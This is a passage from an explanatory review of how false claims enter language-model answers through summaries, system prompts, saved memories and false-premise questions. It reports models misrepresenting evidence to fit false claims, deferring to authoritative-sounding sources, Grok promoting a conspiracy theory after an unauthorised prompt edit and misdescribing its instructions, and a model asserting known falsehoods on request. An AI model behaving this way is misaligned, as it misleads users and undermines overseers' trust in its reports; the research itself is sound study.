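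If the summariser picks the wrong answer, the small model may well repeat it, though Li and colleagues did not plant wrong answers to test this. Their other results suggest that the small model doesn't copy everything in a summary. Adding the correct answer to the start of summaries that lacked it raised scores by less than 10 points, and adding it to the middle usually lowered scores.

They also tried having another model verify the summary. One verifier rewrote the summary to remove unsupported claims, and another kept every claim but tagged the doubtful ones. The table shows F1 scores for answering models from two families and the percentage of cases in which a judge model found hallucinated content.

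| Verifier | Qwen2.5, F1 | Qwen2.5, hallucinated (%) | Qwen3.5, F1 | Qwen3.5, hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 19.1 | 48.0 | 14.9 |
| Rewrites the summary | 44.0 | 18.3 | 57.8 | 15.8 |
| Tags doubtful claims | 35.6 | 18.4 | 45.9 | 13.3 |

Neither verifier removed much of the hallucinated content. Rewriting improved one model's answers and worsened the other's, while tagging worsened both. A third verifier copied every sentence word for word and labelled it as supported or unsupported. In a separate run with Qwen2.5, this third verifier reduced the hallucination rate from 19.7 to 18.2 percent, while the rewriting verifier reduced it to 17.2 percent. The third verifier also avoided most of the loss in F1 that rewriting caused. Each test used 1,000 questions and an automated judge, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

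Stronger answering models gain less from summaries. On one test set, condensing the passages raised F1 by 21 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters but by only 1 point for one with 72 billion. A developer using a strong model could often give it the original passages and avoid the risk that a summariser will add something that isn't in them.

Consumer products also add claims when they answer from documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three of them on questions about a fixed set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. ChatGPT had them in 6 of 15, Gemini in 4 of 10 and NotebookLM in 2 of 15. One response cited a document for a claim about lawmakers reacting to Chinese policy, but the document did not contain that claim.

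### How often ordinary searches return false claims

None of these studies estimates how often ordinary, unmanipulated retrieval brings in false claims, and a published estimate is hard to find. The experiments with altered passages put a false claim in the input and measure how often the model relies on it. Wu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their rates don't represent real-world use. A model that adopts 40 percent of the false claims it retrieves will give 4 wrong answers per 1,000 searches if 1 search in 100 returns such a claim, and 40 if 1 in 10 does.

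Cattan and colleagues had annotators examine ordinary Google results for 458 queries, about nine per query on average, and label the main kind of disagreement among each query's results. The annotators found misinformation for only 5 queries (1.1 percent) and conflicts caused by outdated information for 62 (13.5 percent). Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation is rare among top results because search engines rank it lower.

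The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicting results, so these percentages don't apply to search in general. Many of the queries were about facts that change quickly, so outdated pages are probably overrepresented. False claims could be underrepresented, because annotators were looking for disagreement and would probably have marked a query as having no conflict if every result repeated the same error.

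The rate at which retrieved passages contradict a model's own beliefs does not measure how often the passages are wrong. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that in 58 percent of cases, real retrieved evidence supporting a claim conflicted with what Llama 3.1 8B would have said, compared with 71 and 97 percent for two sets of artificial passages. In many of the conflicts with real evidence, the model may have been wrong. To estimate the passages' error rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of real queries and check the claims in the retrieved passages against independent sources.

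## System prompts that state contested or false claims

A false claim in a system prompt reaches every conversation that uses the prompt, whatever the user asks about, while one in a retrieved passage affects only the searches that return it. A single edit to a system prompt can therefore change a chatbot's answers for all its users.

### Facts among the rules

The November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* gives the model the date and time, its knowledge cutoff (the end of January 2025) and the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, along with rules and a list of Anthropic's products.

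Such information can go out of date. When Willison looked at the page on September 2, 2026, the latest version was from January 18. If it listed Anthropic's newest models, as the November version does, the list had been wrong since at least June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model described the rules for using the tool and said these came from extra blocks of text, which also include notes about memory.

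### Why models rely on system prompts

A model often cannot check the claims in its system prompt. Anthropic's rules for Claude Haiku 4.5 also treat claims differently depending on their source. If a user mentions an event after January 2025, Claude should avoid agreeing or disagreeing, because it can't verify the claim without a search. But Claude should confirm the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models, because its system prompt includes a notice about it. This is reasonable because Anthropic knows when it suspended its own models, but Claude would probably confirm a mistaken notice just as readily.

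AI companies also train models to follow system prompts. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with its own first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to obey developers and users except in specific categories, such as some harmful requests (OpenAI, 2025). The ranking covers instructions rather than statements of fact, but a model trained to obey its system prompt may also tend to treat false claims in it as true.

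In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment doesn't cover honest mistakes, or prompts that other companies write for products built on OpenAI's models.

### Grok on May 14, 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people there, in replies about other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned and what happened in a wrestling match. When a podcast asked for a baseball player's statistics, Grok gave them and then brought up attacks on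 white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Some replies presented the genocide claim as disputed, but *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that others made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans.

xAI explained that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not publish the altered wording.

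Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea of white genocide, Grok answered no. But according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, it also said that it had instructions to treat the genocide claim as true and to include this view even in unrelated replies. Those instructions would explain the baseball reply, but they don't fit well with the replies that called the claim disputed, and language models often make up explanations. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that the prompts xAI later published contained mostly technical instructions and nothing that would have slanted the content, so they don't settle the matter either. The edit may have contained a false claim, an order to raise the subject, or both.

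Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for problems its automated systems miss. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. A similar edit in February, which xAI also blamed on an employee, had made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

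Publishing system prompts helps outsiders track changes to them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows several edits that xAI made to its "Ask Grok" prompt within a week in July 2025, including one that gave Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor". Users of products with secret prompts have no such record and may mistake the effect of an edit for a trait of the model.

These safeguards deal mainly with unauthorised edits. A reviewer could still approve a false claim by mistake, much as Google released the tuning behind Gemini's historical pictures. Users noticed Grok's behaviour quickly because the topic was out of place. If Grok had repeated the claim only when people asked about South Africa, the claim would have been much harder to trace to the prompt.

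No study appears to have measured how often the system prompts of real products contain false claims. Most companies keep their prompts secret, but researchers could start with the ones Anthropic has published. Willison has compiled a dated history of these, which researchers could use to check whether each factual claim was true the whole time its prompt was in use.

### The same claim in two places

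Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested whether a false claim does more harm in the system prompt than in the user's message. The test used the open model Qwen3.5-27B and 300 multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly. Ni added a note from either the session organiser or another participant that named a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B". Some notes also included a persuasive but false argument. The table shows how often the model then answered incorrectly; without a note, it did so about 1 percent of the time.

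| Where the note appeared | Note alone (%) | Note with a false argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 11 | 62 |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 14 | 67 |
| User's message, after the answer options | 22 | 40 |

The first two positions both come just before the question, so comparing them isolates the effect of the system prompt. The note did slightly less harm in the system prompt than before the question in the user's message. The difference was 3.4 points for the note alone and 5.6 points for the note with an argument. With a second, independently written set of prompts, the differences were under 3 points. Moving the note within the user's message had a much larger effect, so an experiment that compares a system prompt with text after the question mostly measures the effect of position.

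System prompts come before the question, and in Ni's tests a false claim backed by an argument did the most harm in that position. But Ni tested only one model, with its longer reasoning mode turned off, and used notes to tell it which option to choose. A false background fact might have a different effect.

Research on text other than false claims suggests that the effect of putting text in the system prompt rather than the user's message depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 writing rules from the system prompt to the user's message, ahead of the task. Claude Haiku then followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules, Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. In *Position is Power* (2025), demographic information about the user affected models' decisions about allocating resources more when it was in the system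 prompt than in the user's message.

### Facts saved about the user

Many chat products save notes about a user and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 notes from donated ChatGPT histories. Only 4 percent came from messages that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something.

GPT-4o compared each note with the user's history. It judged that users had stated 77 percent of the notes, directly or in other words, and that another 14 percent followed logically from what they had written. It rated 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported or contradicted. For example, when one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but would be wrong if the person wanted music for a friend.

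The 65 people with saved notes had about 32 each, so at these rates the average person had about three with weak or no support. Some of these notes may still have been accurate, because GPT-4o had no access to users' uploaded files. In one case it rated a note of the user's name as unsupported, although the user had uploaded a file that may well have contained the name.

Memory systems can also save an assistant's mistakes as facts about the user. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems on long conversations with simulated users, in which the assistant sometimes mentioned false details that the user neither confirmed nor corrected. On the shorter version of the test, MemOS saved 55 percent of these details and Memobase saved 19 percent. But Memobase also saved only 15 percent of the facts it should have, compared with 74 percent for MemOS.

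No system scored above 62 percent for the accuracy of its saved notes. When a user's circumstances changed, the systems missed 37 to 94 percent of the necessary updates. GPT-4o then answered questions using the retrieved notes and gave wrong or invented answers 15 to 30 percent of the time.

If an old fact stays in storage after an updated one is saved, a search can still return the old one. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of two stored facts, that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match a question about his current team almost equally well, so a search based on similarity doesn't reliably rank the newer one first. Across a set of real facts that had changed, this kind of search returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time.

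A fact can become outdated without anyone explicitly correcting it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The researchers wrote 400 such cases and asked three kinds of question about each. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another presupposed it, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan.

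The table shows how often two systems took the change into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the ordinary models, read the conversations themselves. CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built on the older model GPT-4o mini, checks whether each new piece of information invalidates older notes. A "direct" change is a change to the same fact, such as a move to another city, and an "indirect" one affects that fact through something else, such as the broken leg.

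| Question | Gemini, direct (%) | Gemini, indirect (%) | CUPMEM, direct (%) | CUPMEM, indirect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Presupposes the old fact | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordinary request | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but usually accepted the fact when a question presupposed it. Prompt rewriters are therefore risky, because one working from an old note could write such a question. CUPMEM rejected far more of these presuppositions but handled ordinary requests worse than Gemini. Some of the failures would do little harm. For example, a bicycle can need maintenance even while its owner has a broken leg.

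Memory systems often fail even when they retrieve the newer information. LightMem, another memory system in the study, retrieved it for 77.5 percent of the questions that presupposed the old fact, but 99 percent of its answers in those cases failed.

A correct, current note can also lead to bad answers if the model applies it where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with notes about users in their system prompts. In one set of 200 cases, the notes included details from an unrelated part of the user's life, and these distorted the median model's answers in 53 percent of cases. In another 200, the notes recorded the user's beliefs or other traits, and the median model inappropriately deferred to them in 98 percent. GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 4 percent of the first set and 59 percent of the second.

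These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. When they randomly swapped notes between cases in the first set, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level, so the harm depends heavily on which notes accompany which question.

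A system could insert only the notes that closely match the question, but this also removes useful ones. At the strictest setting that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the rate of failures from unrelated details fell from 50 percent to zero, and the rate of deferring to the user's beliefs or traits fell from 88 to 14 percent. But on questions that needed the notes, the failure rate rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another language model choose the notes reduced failures from unrelated details to 31 percent and raised failures on questions that needed the notes from 19 to 27 percent, but it hardly changed how often models deferred to users' beliefs.

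## How models answer questions with false premises

Researchers use false-premise benchmarks, which are sets of questions that assume something untrue, to measure how often models rely on such premises. The premise is usually in the user's message, so the results show how models treat mistaken users and are less direct evidence of how they treat mistakes added by software.

### Where the questions come from

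The title of a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues, *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, is a sample question with a false premise, since no linguist invented the lightbulb. Three larger question sets followed in 2023. CREPE contains real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them have a false presupposition. FalseQA contains questions written for the dataset. (QA)² covers what its title calls "questionable assumptions". Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, quote "How is current stored in power plants?" from CREPE and "How many eyes does the sun have?" from FalseQA.

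Handwritten questions are easy to produce, but many are so odd that a model could spot them by their style. Their labels can also be debatable. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that cleaning FalseQA, which has 687 answerable and 687 unanswerable questions, turned up "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" under both labels.

CREPE avoids the problem of style because its sound and false-premise questions come from the same forum. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 of each to test whether five models were less confident when a premise was false. It reported AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that used the models' confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58, so a developer can't rely on low confidence to reveal a false premise.

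Other researchers generate questions automatically from claims or pictures. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to pick out a fact in a photograph and another to write a question that assumed either that fact or a false replacement. This method takes little effort and produces questions with true and false premises in the same style.

None of these sets shows how often users make such mistakes. Guo and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 500 conversations in WildChat, the collection of real chats that the Microsoft study used, relates to misinformation. CREPE's figure is over a hundred times higher, largely because it counts any false presupposition, while Guo and colleagues looked for false claims that circulate widely and could do harm.

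### What counts as a correction

An answer can reject a premise, accept it or do neither. In their study of German politicians, Sieker and colleagues had seven people label the answers by hand. Llama 3 8B accepted the false premise in 50 percent of its answers and rejected it in 16 percent. The other 34 percent were too vague or irrelevant to classify. Its failure rate is either 50 or 84 percent, depending on whether a vague answer counts as a failure. Only 6 percent of GPT-4o's answers were vague, so this choice affects its failure rate much less.

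*RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI recommendations, scores three skills separately. One is whether the model notices that a request is flawed. Another is whether it identifies the cause, for which it gets 0, 1 or 2 points:

localisation score = points / (2 × number of flaws noticed)

A model that notices 80 of 100 flawed requests would score 0.80 for noticing. If it earns 120 of 160 possible points for identifying the cause, it would score 0.75 for that. The last score measures what the model does next, such as repairing the request, answering conditionally, asking the user or refusing.

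For large benchmarks, researchers usually have a language model judge the answers and check a sample by hand. Guo and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their judge because its scores on 70 queries correlated most closely with people's, at 0.92. The two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

A benchmark also needs questions with true premises, because a model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score on the false ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69 percent of 110 false-premise questions and declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable ones, so its failures came almost entirely from accepting false premises.

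### Falsehoods in circulation

Guo and colleagues built EchoMist, a benchmark of queries based on false claims, such as that 5G phone masts give off harmful radiation. They inspected more than 26,000 chatbot conversations and over 1,000 articles from the fact-checking site Snopes, and collected 531 queries from real conversations and social media posts. GPT-4 then wrote 2,160 more queries in the same patterns, and the researchers reviewed them. Most of the queries assume the false claim, while 606 ask about it directly.

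The scale runs from 1, for an answer that reinforces the false claim, to 5, for an accurate and complete correction. OpenAI's o1 did best of the 15 models on queries that assumed the claim was true, but 25.8 percent of its answers still scored 1, compared with 37.3 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. All the models did much better when the query asked whether the claim was true.

Lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. Llama 3.1 70B judged 81.8 percent of claims correctly in a multiple-choice test, but went along with most of the false ones when a query assumed them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a small model, Minerva-7B, gave wrong answers to 29 of 125 questions that asserted falsehoods. In 25 of these cases, the researchers could read the correct answer in the model's internal activity.

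Wording also made a large difference when the false claim stayed the same. GPT-4 put each EchoMist claim into five kinds of query, including one that stated it openly and one that only presupposed it, for example by asking how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation. Models did worst on queries that only presupposed the claim, passing on the falsehood in about 60 percent of their answers. Minerva-7B also did badly with presuppositions, giving the false answer for 18 of 25 facts. This is worrying for rewritten questions, because a premise added in rewriting is often implied rather than stated.

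Models did worst on claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after their knowledge cutoffs. Most models reinforced these claims more than 70 percent of the time and seldom suggested checking them. A model can't be expected to refute a claim that isn't in its training data, but it could tell the user that it has no information about it. In three open models, uncertainty about a claim correlated negatively with how well the model handled queries that assumed the claim was true (−0.47 to −0.55).

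Training can reduce models' reliance on false premises. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose further training included false-premise questions, beat the original by over 12 percent at detecting and correcting the false claims.

### How strongly the question asserts the premise

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether models that reason at length before answering do better. They took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge that fact-checkers or other researchers had already labelled, and put each one into five queries of increasing strength. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. (It lies to the west.)

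In the neutral query, the user asks the model to verify the claim. In the mild query, the user mentions having come across the claim and asks for more information. In the firm query, the user calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the writing request, the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming the claim. In the writing demand, the user tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

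The table shows how often models disagreed with false claims, with reasoning switched on unless stated.

| Model | Neutral (%) | Mild (%) | Firm (%) | Writing request (%) | Writing demand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 60.7 |
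| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning off | 82.9 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 45.3 |

Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most when the query had the strongest wording, but even then the model failed to reject 41 percent of the false claims. It failed to reject 16 percent when the query was neutral, so the strongest wording added about 25 percentage points to the failure rate.

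According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models fail to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false presuppositions. This range is an average over all five kinds of query, including neutral ones, which contain no presupposition. Without the neutral queries, the range is 29 to 47 percent.

In the last two columns, the task changes as well as the strength of the premise. Someone who asks for a report confirming a claim may want a one-sided text, and a model may write one for that reason. For every model in the table except GPT-5 Mini, accuracy fell more from the firm query to the writing demand than from the neutral query to the firm one. The fall from neutral to firm, about 8 to 15 points, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of assertive wording alone.

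Stronger wording also made models agree more often with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these claims rose from 80 percent with neutral queries to 91 percent with writing demands. Stronger wording apparently made the model more likely to agree whether or not a claim was true, which improves accuracy on true premises but reduces it on false ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two open models supported false claims. The models had expressed doubt in 57 percent of these cases. In 43 percent, they selected or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim.

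GPT-OSS 20B was one of the models tested and also judged the answers. On a sample of 397 answers, its labels matched those of three people well (F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but it was less accurate on answers that took no side (0.80). A judge from another model family gave largely the same labels, so bias towards certain models' answers is unlikely to explain much of the pattern.

Plausibility seems to matter as well as strength. Sieker and colleagues chose premises that were easy to reject, yet GPT-4o accepted 20 percent of those that paired the two left-leaning parties, whose politicians might conceivably visit each other's conferences. It accepted only 4 to 5 percent of those that paired the far-right AfD with another party.

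### Patients' questions and physicians' answers

A correction can fail even when the model makes it clearly. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old woman on insulin who has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter. Diabetic feet can become infected quickly, so she needs a doctor to examine the toe in person. A model might warn her about this but still explain how to remove the splinter.

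These cases came from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. GPT-5 summarised what each patient had asked and what the clinician had actually answered, then flagged exchanges where the two differed substantially. It also listed the false assumptions that the clinician had corrected. This produced 1,103 questions from 33,090 exchanges. A physician checked 300 of the flagged exchanges and found 7 that should not have been included.

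Five models answered 100 of the questions. The researchers scored separately whether each answer addressed at least one false assumption and whether it accommodated the assumption by giving the information requested, so an answer could count as doing both.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption (%) | Accommodated it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72 | 80 |
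| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 74 |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 percent of its answers, since 88 + 73 − 100 = 61. A benchmark scored only on whether answers contain a correction would have counted all of these as successes. Physicians also reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed an assumption. In three of them, the correction made up 5 percent of the text or less.

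The researchers then gave the models a list of the false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed at least one in every answer but still accommodated them, meaning it built on them, 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's accommodation rate fell from 60 to 33 percent.

The study is weaker as a comparison between models and physicians. By design, the set includes only questions that a clinician had redirected and leaves out those that other clinicians answered too literally, so clinicians could hardly fail. A fair comparison would have new physicians answer the same questions without seeing the original replies. The set also has no questions with sound premises, so it can't show whether the models would redirect patients who were right.

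### Results for newer models

All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Some 2026 results come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a false-premise test. According to a summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected false premises honestly 80.0 percent of the time, against 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so scores in its earlier cards aren't comparable.

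Two system cards from 2026 list no separate false-premise test, although both cover honesty in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false, when it judges the harm to be low.

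Independent tests show that models differ widely. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a user's wrong suggestion badly misled two GPT-5.6 models but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5. Models differed even more on BullshitBench, which uses nonsensical prompts instead of false facts. Arena, a site that publishes model rankings, reports that the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 percent across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate.

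However, BullshitBench partly measures style. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the benchmark heavily rewards models for refusing to engage with the prompt. A model that points out the nonsense and then helps with what the user probably meant would score lower, although many users would prefer that answer.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

AI companies have tried to train models not to agree with users just to please them. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a model that resists a user's wrong answer also resists one attributed to a source. They added one of two notes to general-knowledge questions. The first read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In the second, the user claimed to be an expert in the field and said they were "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

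The source note made seven of eight models change between 45 and 88 percent of the answers they had got right without it. The table shows how much each note raised the percentage of wrong answers for five of the models on a matched set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Verified source (points) | User claiming expertise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
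| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The note from the user had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but the note from the source did affect them. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both notes. The two notes had more similar effects on the other three models.

Part of the gap may come from the wording, because "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". In the five open models, a hedged suggestion from a source overturned fewer answers than a verified one. The researchers therefore ran another version with three of the models, in which the prompt attributed the same quoted claim to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". A gap of 20 to 50 points remained. That version still compares an expert with an ordinary user, so it doesn't isolate the difference between a source and a user of equal standing.

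To find out whether the two tendencies work in the same way inside a model, they looked at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts with the source note, subtracted the average for prompts without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that represents the source's influence. They found a direction for the user's influence in the same way. They could then remove either one from an activation h while the model was answering:

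h′ = h − (h · v)v

The formula removes the part of h that points along v, which the dot product h · v measures. If deferring to a source and agreeing with a user were the same tendency, removing either direction should reduce both equally. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that followed the wrong note.

| Model | Direction removed | With source note (points) | With user note (points) |
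|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly reduced the tendency it came from. In OLMo 3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who did.

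The evidence suggests that these are two overlapping tendencies, at least in the three models. Training a model to disagree with users may therefore do little to stop it from deferring to a retrieved page or a note from another program.

### When the user never stated the premise

When a prompt rewriter adds a premise such as "I have Excel 2016" in the user's voice, and the answering model never receives the original request, the model will treat the premise as the user's own. If a benchmark had tested that premise, the rate at which models relied on it would apply directly here. But software adds different premises from those in benchmarks, and the best response is often different too.

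Benchmark premises are mostly about the world, so a well-informed model can reject them using what it learned in training. Many injected premises are about the user, such as their software, diet or budget, and a model can't use general knowledge to tell that these are false. Models probably rely on these premises more than the benchmarks suggest, unless something else in the conversation contradicts them. EchoMist's results for claims from 2025 may be a better guide to this reliance than its overall results, because the models also had little to check those claims against.

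A rewriter can also do harm without adding a new claim, by turning a tentative question into a request that assumes the claim is true. For example, a user might ask whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile, and the rewriter might ask for a report confirming that it is. Sathyanathan and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of change would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on such claims from 16 to 41 percent.

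Benchmarks that attribute every false claim to the user measure agreement with users. A model like GPT-5.4 could do well on them and still defer to false claims in search results or saved notes. Experiments with altered passages are more relevant to claims from those sources. Labelling an added premise may help or hurt, depending on the wording. "Verified from your profile" could make a false note more persuasive, while a hedged label might make the model more careful.

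The usual correction may also confuse a user who never held the false belief. Suppose someone asks for alternatives to the diabetes drug metformin, and a rewriter adds "now that the US has banned it". A model that replies "Metformin is not banned in the US" has corrected the premise and would score well on most benchmarks. But the user, who had never heard of a ban, may wonder why the assistant brought it up, or even suspect that there is some truth in it.

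A better answer might list the alternatives and leave out the ban. Such an answer would score at most 2 out of 5 on Guo and colleagues' scale because it contains no correction, even though it does what the user wanted. MedRedFlag's second measure has a similar problem, because it penalises a model for answering a patient's original question. That penalty is appropriate when the patient is mistaken, but when a rewriter has introduced the mistake, the model should answer the user's original question.

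Ignoring the premise without telling the user also causes a problem, because a false claim in a saved note will keep appearing in later inputs. The model could instead identify the claim's source and check with the user whether it is right. It can do this only if its input shows which words are the user's.

Comparing the input with the user's original request can reveal an injected premise, just as it can reveal details that an orchestrator added. This doesn't work when the mistake is the user's own. Checking every premise has its own drawbacks, but the comparison narrows the search to words the user didn't write.

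### An experiment that varies who added the premise

None of the false-premise benchmarks described here varies who introduced the premise. Kumar and Chopra come closest by attributing the same wrong answer to either a source or a user, and Ni moved a wrong answer between the system prompt and the user's message. In both experiments, the model was told which answer to give, whereas an injected premise is usually a background detail that the model treats as true while answering something else.

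A direct test could start with real requests whose authors are available to say what they meant. For each request, the researchers would write one true and one false premise, some about the world and some about the user, and give the answering model several versions of the input:

| Version | What the answering model receives |
|---|---|
| No premise | The original request |
| User's voice | The request with the premise added in the first person |
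| Original included | The same text, followed by the user's exact words |
| Labelled | The premise marked as an unchecked addition by software |
| Saved note | The premise in a note about the user, before the request |

The version without a premise would show how many errors the model makes anyway, as the neutral queries did in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study. The premise should have the same wording throughout. It should also come before the question wherever possible, because position had a large effect in Ni's tests.

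The researchers would score whether the answer relied on the premise, whether it met the original request, and whether it wrongly attributed the premise to the user. They would also ask the people who wrote the requests whether the answer had confused them. This would measure the harm done by correcting something that the user never said.

The experiment wouldn't need to be large. With about 290 false premises per version, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 30 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. This assumes that each version gets different requests. Using the same requests for every version would usually require fewer premises.

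The most useful comparison would be between premises about the world and premises about the user. If including the original request made the model rely much less on false claims about the user, the model would be checking those claims against the request, since it could not have known the facts otherwise. If its reliance hardly changed, including the request would not be enough, and the software would have to check the claims itself.

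## Checking premises and asking the user

Software can check a request's premises before the answering model acts on them. Many later systems follow the method that Najoung Kim and colleagues set out in "Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?" (2021). Suppose a user types "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", a real search query from (QA)². A model first lists the query's premises, including that a Southampton shipyard built the Titanic. The software then looks for evidence on each premise, for example in Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model labels each one true or false. If any are false, the software tells the answering model to correct them. The model should then reply that the ship was built in Belfast.

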